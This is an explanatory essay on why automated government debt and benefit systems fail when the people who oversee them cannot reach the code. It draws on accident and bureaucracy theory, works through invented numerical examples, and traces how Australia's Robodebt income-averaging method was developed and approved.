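# How automated government debt and benefit systems fail when human oversight is cut off from technical controls

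## What automated debt and benefit systems do, and who controls them

Automated debt and benefit systems are software that governments use to calculate what people may receive from the state, cut or cancel payments, demand money back and flag claims that may be fraudulent. Officials and lawyers call the wider practice automated decision-making (ADM), in which software makes a decision about a person or takes a step that in practice determines the decision. ADM need not involve artificial intelligence. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), uses the term for everything from simple calculators to machine learning, in which a program derives its own patterns from past records.

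New Zealand's welfare ministry makes millions of decisions a year, according to the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026), which announces a bill that lets the ministry automate more of the decisions that need no discretion. Ministers hope for fewer delays, more consistent results and more time for case managers to spend with people. But an error in the code affects every file of the same kind, while a clerk's mistake affects only one. If 1% of several million decisions were wrong, that would be tens of thousands of errors. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), which Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC) wrote for agencies preparing new legislation, lists the risk that automated decision-making will produce many inaccurate decisions in a short time.

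### One decision from start to finish

In an invented example, Parliament passes a law that reduces a benefit by 50 cents for every dollar a recipient earns above $200 a fortnight. Under the same law, money an employer repays for work travel does not count as earnings.

Policy staff turn this into a specification, a set of "business rules" precise enough to program. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, says in its *Automated Decision Making Better Practice Guide* (2025) that each rule needs authority in legislation and should cite the section it came from. Together, the rules should follow the structure of the Act closely enough for someone to compare the two by hand. If the policy staff in the example forget the travel exception, a programmer who codes the specification perfectly will reproduce their error.

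Programmers then write the code. As the Commonwealth Ombudsman points out, publishing the business rules does not show whether the code carries them out, so policy staff should help run test cases. *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Andrews, 2022) criticizes many government systems for producing a result without recording the legal rules and data behind it, which an official then has to reconstruct when someone challenges the result.

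The next component is the data, which often come from another agency that collected them for a different purpose. The Ombudsman's guide advises agencies to agree early on the definitions of words such as "spouse" and "income", because two databases can use the same word for different things. It also warns that when the system fills in fields from older or outside records, a flaw can enter without any officer examining it.

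Suppose the recipient earns $300 a fortnight and declares it correctly. Her employer also repays $80 of travel costs, so the tax office's file shows $380. The software should take $50 off her payment. Its arithmetic is correct, but it uses the tax figure and takes off $90. It then calculates that she was overpaid by $40 every fortnight, which adds up to a debt of $1,040 over a year of 26 fortnights.

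The notice sent to the recipient should give the findings of fact, the legal basis and the ways to appeal, in plain English. The Ombudsman does not accept a bare printout of the outcome as a statement of reasons. The recipient can pay, complain to the agency or an ombudsman, ask the agency for an internal review, or go on to a tribunal or court. Every option except paying depends on the recipient noticing that something is wrong, which is hard if the letter gives only the word "income" and a total.

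### Three kinds of system

Some systems calculate entitlements using fixed rules, such as a program that reduces a payment by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $200. Others match data by comparing two agencies' records about a person and flagging discrepancies, such as $300 in one file and $380 in the other. A discrepancy doesn't show which record is right. A third group calculates risk scores to rank people or claims for checking, so a fraud team might receive the 500 highest-scoring claims each week. A high score is a reason to check a claim but doesn't establish anything about the person who made it.

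Agencies often use a score to select a person, then a data match to find a discrepancy, and then a fixed rule to convert that discrepancy into a sum of money.

In a rule-based system, a person wrote each rule and can point to the section of the Act it came from, whereas nobody wrote the weights in a machine learning model. This distinction is more useful than the one Andrews draws, which is that rule-based systems always give the same output for the same inputs and machine learning does not. A trained model will usually return the same score for the same file unless someone retrains it.

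Most of the known failures in this field involved simple rules. *Automated Decision-Making in NSW* (Weatherall, Henman and colleagues, 2024) reviews four Australian examples of troubled automation and structured assessment, including the federal Robodebt scheme. None used advanced AI techniques, though two, in policing and child protection, used risk assessment tools. The report's survey of the New South Wales state government suggests that such software is common. The 77 departments and agencies that replied, out of 206, reported 136 systems in use, in preparation or recently dropped. Of these, 45 used structured tools that lead an official through a decision, 24 were fully automated on fixed rules and 18 assessed risk or profiled people. These numbers are rough because the survey was voluntary, respondents could choose more than one category and they classified the technology of only 99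 systems.

A person with access to a fixed rule can read it, and could have compared it with the statute in an afternoon. So the questions to ask about a failure are who had access to the rule and what they were able to do once they had read it. If the harm had come from models that nobody could interpret, the obvious remedy would instead be better methods of explaining them.

### Technical control and human oversight

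A technical control is anything built into the system that limits or checks what it does, such as a coded rule, a validation test, a hold, a log, or a switch that stops it. In the example, a hold could delay the letter until someone had seen a payslip. Human oversight means having people whose duty is to check automated decisions, individually or as a whole, and correct them.

Effective oversight requires two powers. An override lets a person replace the software's result in a single case. Authority to stop, which a named person or body must hold, is the power to halt the whole automated process. An official with only an override can cancel the woman's $1,040 debt, but the next thousand letters with the same fault will still go out.

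Governments divide these things up roughly as follows, though arrangements vary.

| Body | Hold on the software | Responsibility for decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy department | Writes or approves the business rules; seldom sees the code | Advises the minister on what the law requires |
| Delivery agency | Runs the system and sets what its staff can do in it | Issues the decisions, reviews them and handles complaints |
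| IT branch | Changes code, runs tests, keeps logs | Rarely answers for any one person's decision |
| Vendor (an outside company that builds, runs or maintains the system) | May be the only party able to read or alter its product | Answers to the agency under a contract, not to recipients |
| Ombudsman | None | Investigates complaints and recommends changes |
| Tribunal or court | None | Replaces or sets aside decisions that people bring to it |

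The first four bodies in this table each have some control over the software. The ombudsman, tribunals and courts, which examine decisions from outside, have none. Only the delivery agency both runs the system and reviews its decisions. Legal scholars have noticed a similar division. Ng's book *Combatting the Code* argues for attention to managerial controls inside agencies alongside legal and political accountability from outside, according to *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making* (2025), a commentary on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW.

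An ombudsman's influence depends largely on persuasion, and neither the NSW nor the Commonwealth Ombudsman can edit an agency's code. The NSW Ombudsman's *Automated decision making systems* invites complaints about improper design as well as improper use, so a complaint can address an earlier stage of the process than an appeal against one decision usually does. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Use of automated decision making by government consultation paper submission* describes part of the office's purpose as influencing agencies to be lawful and fair.

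An agency remains legally responsible for a system when it hires a vendor to build it. The Better Practice Guide applies the same principles to vendor-built and in-house systems, and adds contract management for those built by vendors. However, the agency can lose the ability to see how the software works, because vendors may protect it through copyright or commercial confidentiality, as Andrews notes.

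When an Australian law allows decisions by software, OPC tells agencies to nominate a person by position, usually the minister or the head of the agency, and the law then treats the software's decisions as that person's own. There is good reason for this, because in 2021 it looked doubtful whether Australia's main federal statute on judicial review covered fully automated decisions. The leading judgment required a human mental process. AUSPUBLAW's *The Rise of Automated Decision-Making in the Administrative State* (2021) raised the concern that agencies might automate to stay out of court. Nominating a person should make it easier to say whose decision it is, but it doesn't help that person, who may answer for millions of decisions, find out that the travel exception is missing.

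### Four ways they come apart

In the simplest failure, no one checks the decision before it is sent. When the two income figures differ, the software calculates a debt and sends a letter demanding payment. The person who owes the money is then the first to examine the decision. This can happen even when every technical control works as its designers intended.

Elsewhere an official does look at the case but cannot change the result. Assessors for Australian aged care were in this position with a mandatory assessment tool, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026), a preprint on American welfare software, makes the general point that a front-line official could once soften a rule for one person, but once the rule is in the code, only a redesign of the system can soften it. An override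 button is one such redesign, and before the first case arrives, somebody decides whether to include it.

Officials may also have the button but lack the information or time to use it well. Andrews describes front-line staff with little means of finding out why the software reached a result, let alone explaining it to the person across the counter. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that a system can generate new information about someone, such as a calculated income, without showing the decision-maker how reliable it is. An official with a hundred flagged cases to clear in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has four and a half minutes for each, which is too little time even to ask for a payslip.

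Finally, someone may know about the fault but have no authority to stop the system. A tribunal member cancels the $1,040 debt and sees exactly why it was wrong, but has power only over the cases that people bring. A call-centre worker hears the same complaint nine times in a week. A programmer finds the missing exception but needs someone else's approval to change a business rule. Andrews considers monitoring pointless without skilled staff who can act on what it shows or report it to their superiors. The Better Practice Guide recommends that agencies settle early who will act on complaints data, plan for large-scale errors before a system starts, and be able to turn off parts of it while officers decide by hand. These precautions are sensible, but the guide's checklist is not mandatory, and being able to turn off part of a system helps only if the person who learns of the fault can reach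 someone authorised to do so.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when there isn't enough evidence to settle a dispute. Ordinarily, an agency that says a person owes money has to prove it. The burden shifts to the recipient when the agency treats the software's output as correct unless she disproves it. In the example, she needs a year of payslips that separate wages from travel money. If the employer has closed, or she threw the payslips away, she owes $1,040.

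A notice with a due date and a request for documents is enough to shift the burden of proof to the recipient in practice, even if no statute says so and a court would still put it on the agency. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, a polemical opinion piece about American benefit systems, calls this a flipped burden. It also cites the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which bars an agency from cutting off someone's benefits because of a computer match without first verifying the match and letting the person respond. The verification requirement keeps the burden on the agency, because a chance to respond would, alone, still leave the recipient to find the evidence.

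How many people this affects depends on how often the system is wrong. A false positive is a person whom the system wrongly flags as overpaid, ineligible or fraudulent. Precision is the share of flagged cases that the system flags rightly:

precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

Precision can be low even when the software looks accurate. If 2,000 of 100,000 recipients have been overpaid and the system catches 90 per cent of them, it flags 1,800 people correctly. If it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 98,000, it produces 4,900 false positives. It has sorted about 95 per cent of all recipients correctly, but precision is 1,800 ÷ 6,700, or 27 per cent, so nearly three of every four flagged people were not overpaid. If 20,000 recipients had been overpaid, precision would be 82 per cent with the same error rates. A match that works well on a narrow group of doubtful claims can therefore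 do badly when an agency extends it to everybody.

The effect on those 4,900 people depends on what a flag triggers. If an official checks each case first, the agency pays for 4,900 wasted checks. If a flag triggers a debt notice, the 4,900 people must pay or spend their own time looking for payslips. Dedyaev treats who bears the burden of false positives as the best single indicator of a welfare system's purpose. A system meant to support people leaves that burden with the state, while one meant to control them shifts it to recipients. On this account, an effective appeal procedure returns part of the burden to the agency, and it is the only mechanism within the system that does so.

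Shifting the burden also makes the agency's figures less accurate. Suppose that only 30 per cent of the wrongly flagged people contest the debt, and all of them win. The agency learns of 1,470 errors in 6,700 flags. If it counts everyone who paid without contesting as a correct flag, it will calculate its precision as 78 per cent, when the true figure is 27 per cent. An honest manager reading that number would see little reason to stop.

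### The claim to test

One explanation for the harm these systems have done is that the people accountable for the decisions cannot see or change what the software does, while those who run it are not accountable for the decisions. If that is right, the records of a failure should show that the people who knew about the fault were not the ones who could correct it, and agencies that connect the two groups should do better.

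The claim that these systems fail because human oversight is cut off from technical controls would be weaker if a senior official knew of the fault and could have stopped the system, but let it run. It would also be weaker if reviewers approved the software's mistakes despite having good information, enough time and the freedom to overrule the software. Some systems may also have carried out a harsh or unlawful policy much as the people in charge intended. In those cases, a tighter link between oversight and code would only have meant that the system carried out the policy more reliably.

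## Theories of why controls and oversight come apart

Most of the theory relevant to this claim is older than the benefit systems it now helps to explain, and some of it comes from studies of chemical plants and accidents. It gives specific reasons why the people responsible for decisions might lose control of the software.

### Coding a rule moves the discretion

A street-level bureaucrat is a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion over what to give or refuse them. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, Bovens and Zouridis (2002) traced what happened to these officials in the Dutch systems for student grants and traffic fines.

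The early grants officers had very wide discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But automating one step forces an agency to standardise the step before it. A printed letter needs a fixed set of outcomes, which need a fixed method of assessment, which determines the questions on the form. By the early 1980s, officers could only accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice they pressed a button to accept. After a new Student Finance Act in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected.

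Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. It becomes a system-level bureaucracy once applicants enter their own data and nobody in the agency handles individual cases. The staff who remain build and link the systems, manage production, or deal with questions and objections.

Somebody still has to interpret the law's vague words, but now does so once, for everyone, while designing the system. The missing travel exception in the invented example resembles a real case, in which the student finance system contained a reading of the travel expense rules that the administrative court rejected. The older controls on officials, such as a superior's signature or an appeal to a court, apply to one decision at a time. Bovens and Zouridis therefore ask who checks the designers, and they want parliament to be able to examine and correct the digital version of its rules.

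It is hard to say how much of the rigidity came from the code, because Dutch lawmakers changed the law at the same time. Before 1990, a prosecutor could reduce a fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign had been missing. Neither the new system nor the new law allowed this. Bovens and Zouridis count legal policy staff as well as programmers among the designers, so the people who write the rules into software may know the statute well.

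They also cite research by Groothuis and Svensson, which found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily. In a footnote, they conclude that the screen-level bureaucracy, which keeps a human in the process, may be the worst of the three arrangements.

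### The people left to watch

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process control, is the classic account of why people do badly in that middle position. It describes a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and automates everything possible. The operator still has to do whatever the designer could not automate, while also watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

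Taking over from an automated system requires skills that decay without use. People learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the results, so the first generation of monitors relies on what it learned as manual operators, and the next generation lacks that knowledge. Operators seem to have sensed this. Bainbridge knew of a plant where they switched the process to manual at night unless management was present.

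Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Management also asks operators to check a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task", since operators cannot redo the calculations as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

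"Impossible" is too strong for a benefits office, because a debt calculation doesn't change while an officer checks it, and an officer with the payslips can redo it by hand. The half-hour limit applies to rare events, whereas a fraud queue may consist mostly of wrong flags. The loss of knowledge applies much more closely to benefits work. An officer who has never assessed an income by hand may not know that a tax record can include repaid travel costs, and she will not find out if nobody tells her how the appeals ended.

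Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems "should fail obviously" and that computers make decisions using methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the process should shut itself down. This is easier for benefit agencies collecting debts than for airlines, because a doubtful debt notice can usually wait a month without hurting anyone, while a plane cannot stop in mid-air. Halting benefit payments, however, can hurt people.

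*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a loose reply to *Ironies of Automation*, criticises specialists for treating variation in how people work as a liability, even though few of their own solutions would work without it. For example, only an officer who went beyond the procedure and phoned the employer would find the travel money.

### What a review queue can fix

In the earlier example of 100,000 claims, the software flagged 1,800 claims correctly and 4,900 wrongly, a precision of 27%. Suppose the agency now gives an officer 30 minutes to review each flag before a notice goes out.

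6,700 flags × 0.5 hours = 3,350 hours

That is about 447 working days of seven and a half hours, or roughly a year's work for two officers. Suppose also that the reviewers remove half the wrong flags and none of the right ones.

precision after review = 1,800 ÷ (1,800 + 2,450) = 42%

So the agency still wrongly accuses 2,450 people, and more than half of its notices are false. For 90% of notices to be correct, the reviewers would have to catch 4,700 of the 4,900 wrong flags, or 96%.

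Suppose someone improves the rule so that the software flags 1% of correctly paid claims instead of 5% and still catches the same overpayments.

| Arrangement | People wrongly accused | Precision | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, no review | 4,900 | 27% | 0 |
| Old rule, review removes half the wrong flags | 2,450 | 42% | 3,350 |
| Better rule, no review | 980 | 65% | 0 |
| Better rule, review removes half the wrong flags | 490 | 79% | 1,390 |

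These figures are invented, and a real rule may not be so easy to repair. "Half" is also a guess, but experiments on automation bias (people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other information should make them doubt it) can replace it with measurements. Still, the arithmetic shows why reviewing single cases is a weak substitute for access to the rule. An agency that separates reviewers from the rule also wastes what they learn. The reviewers in this example removed 2,450 flags, and if they wrote down their reasons, they may know that most involved repaid travel. The people who maintain the rule could use those reasons if they received them.

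Reviewers may approve a decision without checking the records behind it. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes a "verification gap" that arises when approving a finished draft takes less work than reconstructing the record behind it. The official keeps the formal right to decide, but practical control passes to whoever selects the documents and writes the draft. Niu bases the idea on imperial China, where emperors held final authority but could not personally process all the reports and appointments. An officer who sees a calculated debt and an "approve" button, but no payslip, is in much the same position as those emperors.

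### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) to find faults like a reviewer's list that never reaches the programmers. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, she wanted investigators to go beyond assigning blame and to include social and organisational structures among the causes of accidents. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) quotes her attributing accidents to "inadequate control or enforcement of constraints" on behaviour that affects safety, which can happen without any component breaking.

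*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) defines the parts of the model. A controller is whoever or whatever tries to keep a process within bounds. It uses control actions to do this and learns about the process through feedback. From the feedback it forms a process model, which is its beliefs about the current state of things, and a control algorithm selects actions based on those beliefs. In Thomas's example, a computer disables a spacecraft's thruster in flight because its process model is wrong.

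A benefits agency has at least two such loops, one above the other.

| Part of the loop | Software controls payments | Managers control the software |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The benefit program | Senior managers of the delivery agency |
| Control actions | Pay, reduce, demand repayment | Approve a rule, order a hold, stop the process |
| Controlled process | One person's payments | The program and every notice it sends |
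| Feedback | Declarations, tax records, objections | Appeals, complaints, samples of checked cases |
| Process model | "She earned $380 this fortnight" | "Most of our debts are right" |
| Control algorithm | The coded rule | The managers' policy on when to step in |

The lower loop fails at the process model. The program took the tax office's $380 as the woman's earnings and then followed its rule. The upper loop fails at the feedback, because managers who hear only from the few who appeal conclude that the program works. It can also fail at the control action, because the programmer who finds the missing exception has an accurate process model but no authority to change the rule. In STAMP's terms, the separation claim is that the control action belongs to people with a false process model rather than to those with an accurate one.

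Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare distinguish four ways in which a control action can be unsafe, and all of them have counterparts in a benefits office:

- Nobody takes an action that safety requires. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) puts a reviewer who could overturn a wrong recommendation, and doesn't, in this class.
- The controller takes an action that does harm, such as demanding money from someone who owes nothing.
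- The action comes at the wrong time, as when managers order a hold the week after the letters went out.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long. An agency that keeps deducting money after a tribunal has cancelled the debt is doing the latter.

### What a STAMP analysis can miss

Safety engineers use STAMP for prediction as well as investigation, through a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts draw the control structure, list the unsafe control actions and work out how each could happen. Leveson (2026) argues for this approach in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, saying that most safety tools are 50 to 70 years old and rest on assumptions about causes that are no longer complete. Several other writers discussed STPA's limits in the same year.

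In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recommend STAMP but warn that an analysis is valid only within the frame the analyst chooses. The more detailed the frame, the more likely people are to mistake a passed analysis for a safe system. They also ask whether something is lost when analysts translate social harms into engineering terms. For a benefits agency, the frame can determine whether a program passes. If the analysts define the loss as "overpayments that the agency fails to recover", a program that sends out thousands of false notices could pass. If they add "a person pays a debt she does not owe", the same program fails.

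Kroll and colleagues describe an older dispute between the sociologist Charles Perrow and researchers who study high-reliability organisations. Both sides agree that accidents arise from complexity, but they disagree on whether added controls make a system safer or merely more complex. Kroll and colleagues side with Leveson, who accepts an added control if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model, but prefers a redesign that removes the hazard. The review queue supports her preference, because the better rule saved more people from false notices than the reviewers did and also shortened the queue.

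STPA examines the control structure as designed, so slow decay is easy to overlook. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) compares it with other methods on a hypothetical company that uses AI to write its own code. One of them, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), traces how ordinary variation in daily work can add up to a hazard without any control failing outright. In the review queue, a growing backlog might cut the 30 minutes to 20 and then to 10 while the diagram of the process stayed the same. Carlucci and colleagues also concede that different analysts would plausibly draw different structures and find different hazards, which they regard as normal for qualitative methods.

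Harel (2026) objects that STPA assumes people can identify most hazardous scenarios during design. This is a serious problem for large, complex networks of machines. It is less serious for a benefit rule that omits an exception, because a lawyer could have found the omission beforehand by comparing the rule with the Act.

A more important problem here is that STAMP can be made to fit nearly any harm. If a minister knowingly orders unlawful debts, an analyst can call this parliament's inadequate control of the minister. STAMP is useful for deciding where to look for a failure of control, but finding one does not show that the separation of oversight from code caused the harm.

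### Where the blame lands

The problem of many hands arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that it becomes hard to hold anyone responsible for it. A false debt, for example, might involve a policy officer who forgot an exception, a programmer who coded what the specification contained, a vendor that delivered what the contract required and a reviewer who approved a figure that looked normal. Kroll and colleagues attribute the problem partly to complexity and partly to organisations that treat failures as inevitable.

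Somebody still often gets the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a failure of the whole system despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that deforms to absorb a collision. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed a person pushing a bicycle in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim.

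Elish's account of Air France flight 447 explains how people come to be blamed when an automated system fails. The autopilot had not malfunctioned by the standards of its certification process, and no certification covered the interaction between autopilot and crew, so the official account could find fault only with the pilots. Similarly, a benefit program that has passed its acceptance tests has not officially malfunctioned, so the blame falls on the officer who clicked "approve" or the recipient who did not send her payslips. If the agency has removed the officer, only the recipient is left to blame.

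Blame comes after the harm, so this theory can explain why false notices continue but not why the first one was sent. An agency that finds its reviewers at fault will retrain them and leave the rule alone. Early factory owners likewise blamed injuries on careless workers, until engineers began to build machines that could not proceed before the operator had taken the safe action. The equivalent here would be a program that cannot issue a debt notice until an officer has attached a payslip. But calling a reviewer a crumple zone excuses too much if she had the payslip, plenty of time and a working override and still approved the false debt, because she had real control over the decision.

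### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that the policy was unlawful or harsh from the start, and the software carried it out. Papers from before the system was built can help test this. If they show that ministers or senior officials had advice that the method was unlawful, understood it and went ahead, the policy was to blame. If the advice stayed in a lawyer's file and the people who approved the rule never saw it, the separation of oversight from technical controls could still explain the failure. Another test is whether clerks following the same instructions by hand would have raised the same debts. If so, the fault was in the instructions, and the software only repeated it in more cases.

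Savings targets are a stronger rival explanation, because they can have an effect even in an agency where everybody has the facts. Dedyaev argues that an agency can count the money it saves and the fraud it detects within a single budget cycle, but has no figure to report for the harm it prevents. Budget pressure therefore moves a system towards control, and reversing that takes a court, a legislature or a scandal. In Dedyaev's account, Michigan turned on MiDAS, its system for detecting unemployment fraud, with one administrative decision, and reversing that decision took nine years and a $20 million settlement.

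Kroll and colleagues describe a case outside government in which the organization clearly had the information it needed. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a stress test, found that rising interest rates would damage the bank's bond holdings, and changed the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

An agency could test the incentive explanation by counting towards its target only the debts that an independent check has confirmed. This would remove the reward for raising false debts without giving anyone new access to the code. If false debts then fell sharply, incentives had been causing many of them.

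Weak appeals are harder to distinguish from a separation between oversight and technical controls, since managers learn of some errors through appeals. People may never appeal because the deadline is short or the letter gives no reasons, and that can happen even where managers and programmers work side by side. Or people may appeal and win, and the agency refunds them one by one without changing the rule. Only the second pattern is good evidence of separation. The share of people who contest, the share who win, and the number of wins that led to a software change would help show which pattern occurred.

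Bainbridge's argument can also count against the claim. If people monitor poorly whatever powers they have, even well-equipped reviewers will let errors through, and giving them better access and more authority will help less than expected.

A failure can easily have several of these causes at once, and dates are probably the best way to tell them apart. An investigator needs to know when somebody first understood the fault, when somebody with authority to stop the system learned of it, and when the system stopped. If the person with authority learned of the fault only after years, and the system stopped soon afterwards, that supports the separation claim. If that person learned of it quickly and the letters kept going out for years, incentives or the policy itself are better explanations. Slow reporting can also have more than one cause, because managers who make it clear that bad news is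 unwelcome will hear it late, however good their access to the code.

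## The Australian inquiry into Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an Australian government scheme that demanded money back from people who had received income support. From 2015 to 2019, officials spread a person's yearly earnings evenly over fortnights and treated the result as proof of what they had earned while on benefit. A public inquiry later obtained the emails, drafts and legal advice behind the scheme, which show when officials understood the fault in this method and what they did next.

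### What a royal commission can do

A royal commission is a temporary public inquiry with the power to demand documents and summon witnesses. The Australian government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme in August 2022, under the former judge Catherine Holmes, to examine how the scheme began, how it ran and what officials did when people raised concerns. The Commission issued 180 notices to produce documents, received more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard evidence from 115 witnesses.

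Holmes could make findings of fact, recommend reforms and refer people to investigators, but she could not convict anyone or order compensation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) contains 57 recommendations. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's preface and overview. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has released a summary of the chapters that the Attorney-General's Department wrote for other agencies.

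Robodebt mainly involved two departments. The Department of Social Services was responsible for policy and had the experts on social security law. The Department of Human Services, the delivery agency, designed the scheme and ran Centrelink, the service that pays benefits.

### The step that automation removed

The delivery agency had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to say what it had paid and when. The agency could demand money only after these steps. Officers seldom averaged a person's income, and usually did so when the person agreed that their pay had been regular.

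In its 2015–16 budget, the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years from a package of welfare measures, mostly through a new way of handling these discrepancies. Whiteford notes that later versions aimed to recover more, from additional years. The first version covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. The old method would have taken 43 years to get through them at 20,000 files a year.

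The Commission's overview describes the new process in enough detail to set out its steps:

1. Software compared the annual pay that employers had reported to the tax office with the income that the recipient had declared.
2. If the two differed, the agency wrote to the recipient and told her to go online and explain.
3. If she did not reply, could not explain the difference, or agreed with the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period of employment that the employer had given.
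4. If the averaged income would have reduced her benefit below what she had received, the software recorded a debt, often with a 10% penalty, and the agency began to collect it.

Robodebt removed the officer who established what a person had actually earned in each fortnight. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's report as saying that during the online phase there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts or notifying people of them. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reported that the Commission also called the coded rules extremely rigid.

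Recipients now had to find out their fortnightly earnings themselves. In Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, a Senate committee described the checking as largely outsourced to individuals. They might need payslips from five years earlier, although the agency's website had advised people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had closed, others were unhelpful, and some recipients did not want a former boss to learn that they had been on benefits.

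Many people never had a real chance to reply. The agency used old postal addresses and online accounts that former recipients might no longer check, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. Staff also deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. People who did respond could fare just as badly as those who didn't, because anyone who logged in and confirmed a correct annual total had no warning that the software would then average it.

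By 27 January 2017, the agency had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Averaging was the usual outcome, although officials defended it as a "last resort". *Challenging debts*, a Parliament of Australia report, quotes evidence from a recipient who summed up the agency's position as "Here's your debt; pay it or prove you don't owe it." Nobody had explained this recipient's debt of $3,154.11.

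### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a benefit rule ignores the first $150 a recipient earns in a fortnight and cuts the benefit by 60 cents for every dollar above that. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, while she is not on benefit. She then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. She has received the right amount, so she owes nothing.

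Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. Divided by 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 each.

| | 13 fortnights in work, off benefit | 13 fortnights out of work, on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Correct cut to her benefit | No benefit to cut | $0 |
| Cut after averaging | No benefit to cut | $510 |

The false debt follows from the last row:

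0.60 × ($1,000 − $150) = $510 a fortnight

$510 × 13 = $6,630

A 10% penalty would bring it to $7,293.

The arithmetic and the $26,000 are correct. The error is the assumption that she earned the money at a constant rate. If the employer had reported that the job lasted only 13 fortnights, the software could have put $2,000 into each of those and nothing into the rest, and there would have been no debt. But employers did not have to report a period more precise than the financial year.

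Averaging can also miss a real overpayment. Someone on benefit all year who earns $300 every second fortnight and declares none of it is overpaid $90 in each of 13 fortnights, or $1,170 in total. His average income is $150 a fortnight, too little to reduce his benefit, so the software finds no debt. The method is reliable only for people with steady pay, and many people on benefits don't have it. In 2014 about 53% of Australian casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next, according to official statistics cited by Austaxpolicy.

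The Social Security Act based a person's entitlement on their actual income in each fortnight, so that someone who earned nothing in a given fortnight would get help then. Averaging, which the law did not require, defeated this purpose by treating income as if it had been earned evenly across fortnights.

### How averaging dropped out of the Cabinet paper

The idea came from the delivery agency's compliance branch, whose staff were under pressure to do more checks. In June 2014 they wrote that legislation was not a barrier, citing a section of the Act that permits averaging only in certain circumstances. Neither of the two officers who proposed the method was a lawyer. The Commission found no evidence that they knew then that it was unlawful, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's copy of the summary.

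In October they discussed the idea with the policy department at informal meetings without agendas or minutes. The policy staff disliked it and asked their own lawyers, who advised that a debt based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Separate policy advice made a similar point. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful* reports that the Commission found no evidence that the policy department gave the November legal advice to the delivery agency at the time. SBS News, covering the hearings, went further and wrote that this failure had allowed the scheme to go ahead.

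The silence deserves less weight because the delivery agency had its own warning. Its 2014 analysis showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the debts that staff had calculated by hand. The percentage doesn't show the size or direction of the differences, but it should have been enough to stop anyone from calling an averaged figure a debt without checking it.

The legal objection also reached the agency within a few months. On 16 January 2015, a policy official strongly advised Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of the policy department, against the proposal. Four days later, her department sent the agency a list of objections. Mark Withnell, the agency's general manager for business integrity, forwarded it to his staff with the words "DO NOT FORWARD". They drafted a reply that did not answer the legal point. By 23 January, Withnell had edited a draft brief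 for ministers to remove every reference to averaging and to any need for new legislation.

The policy department got part of its warning back into the final brief, which went to ministers on 12 February. Officials wrote that the department had advised that legislation would have to change, but they did not make it obvious that averaging was the reason. On 20 February, the Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, agreed that the departments should develop the proposal and work on the necessary changes to policy and law.

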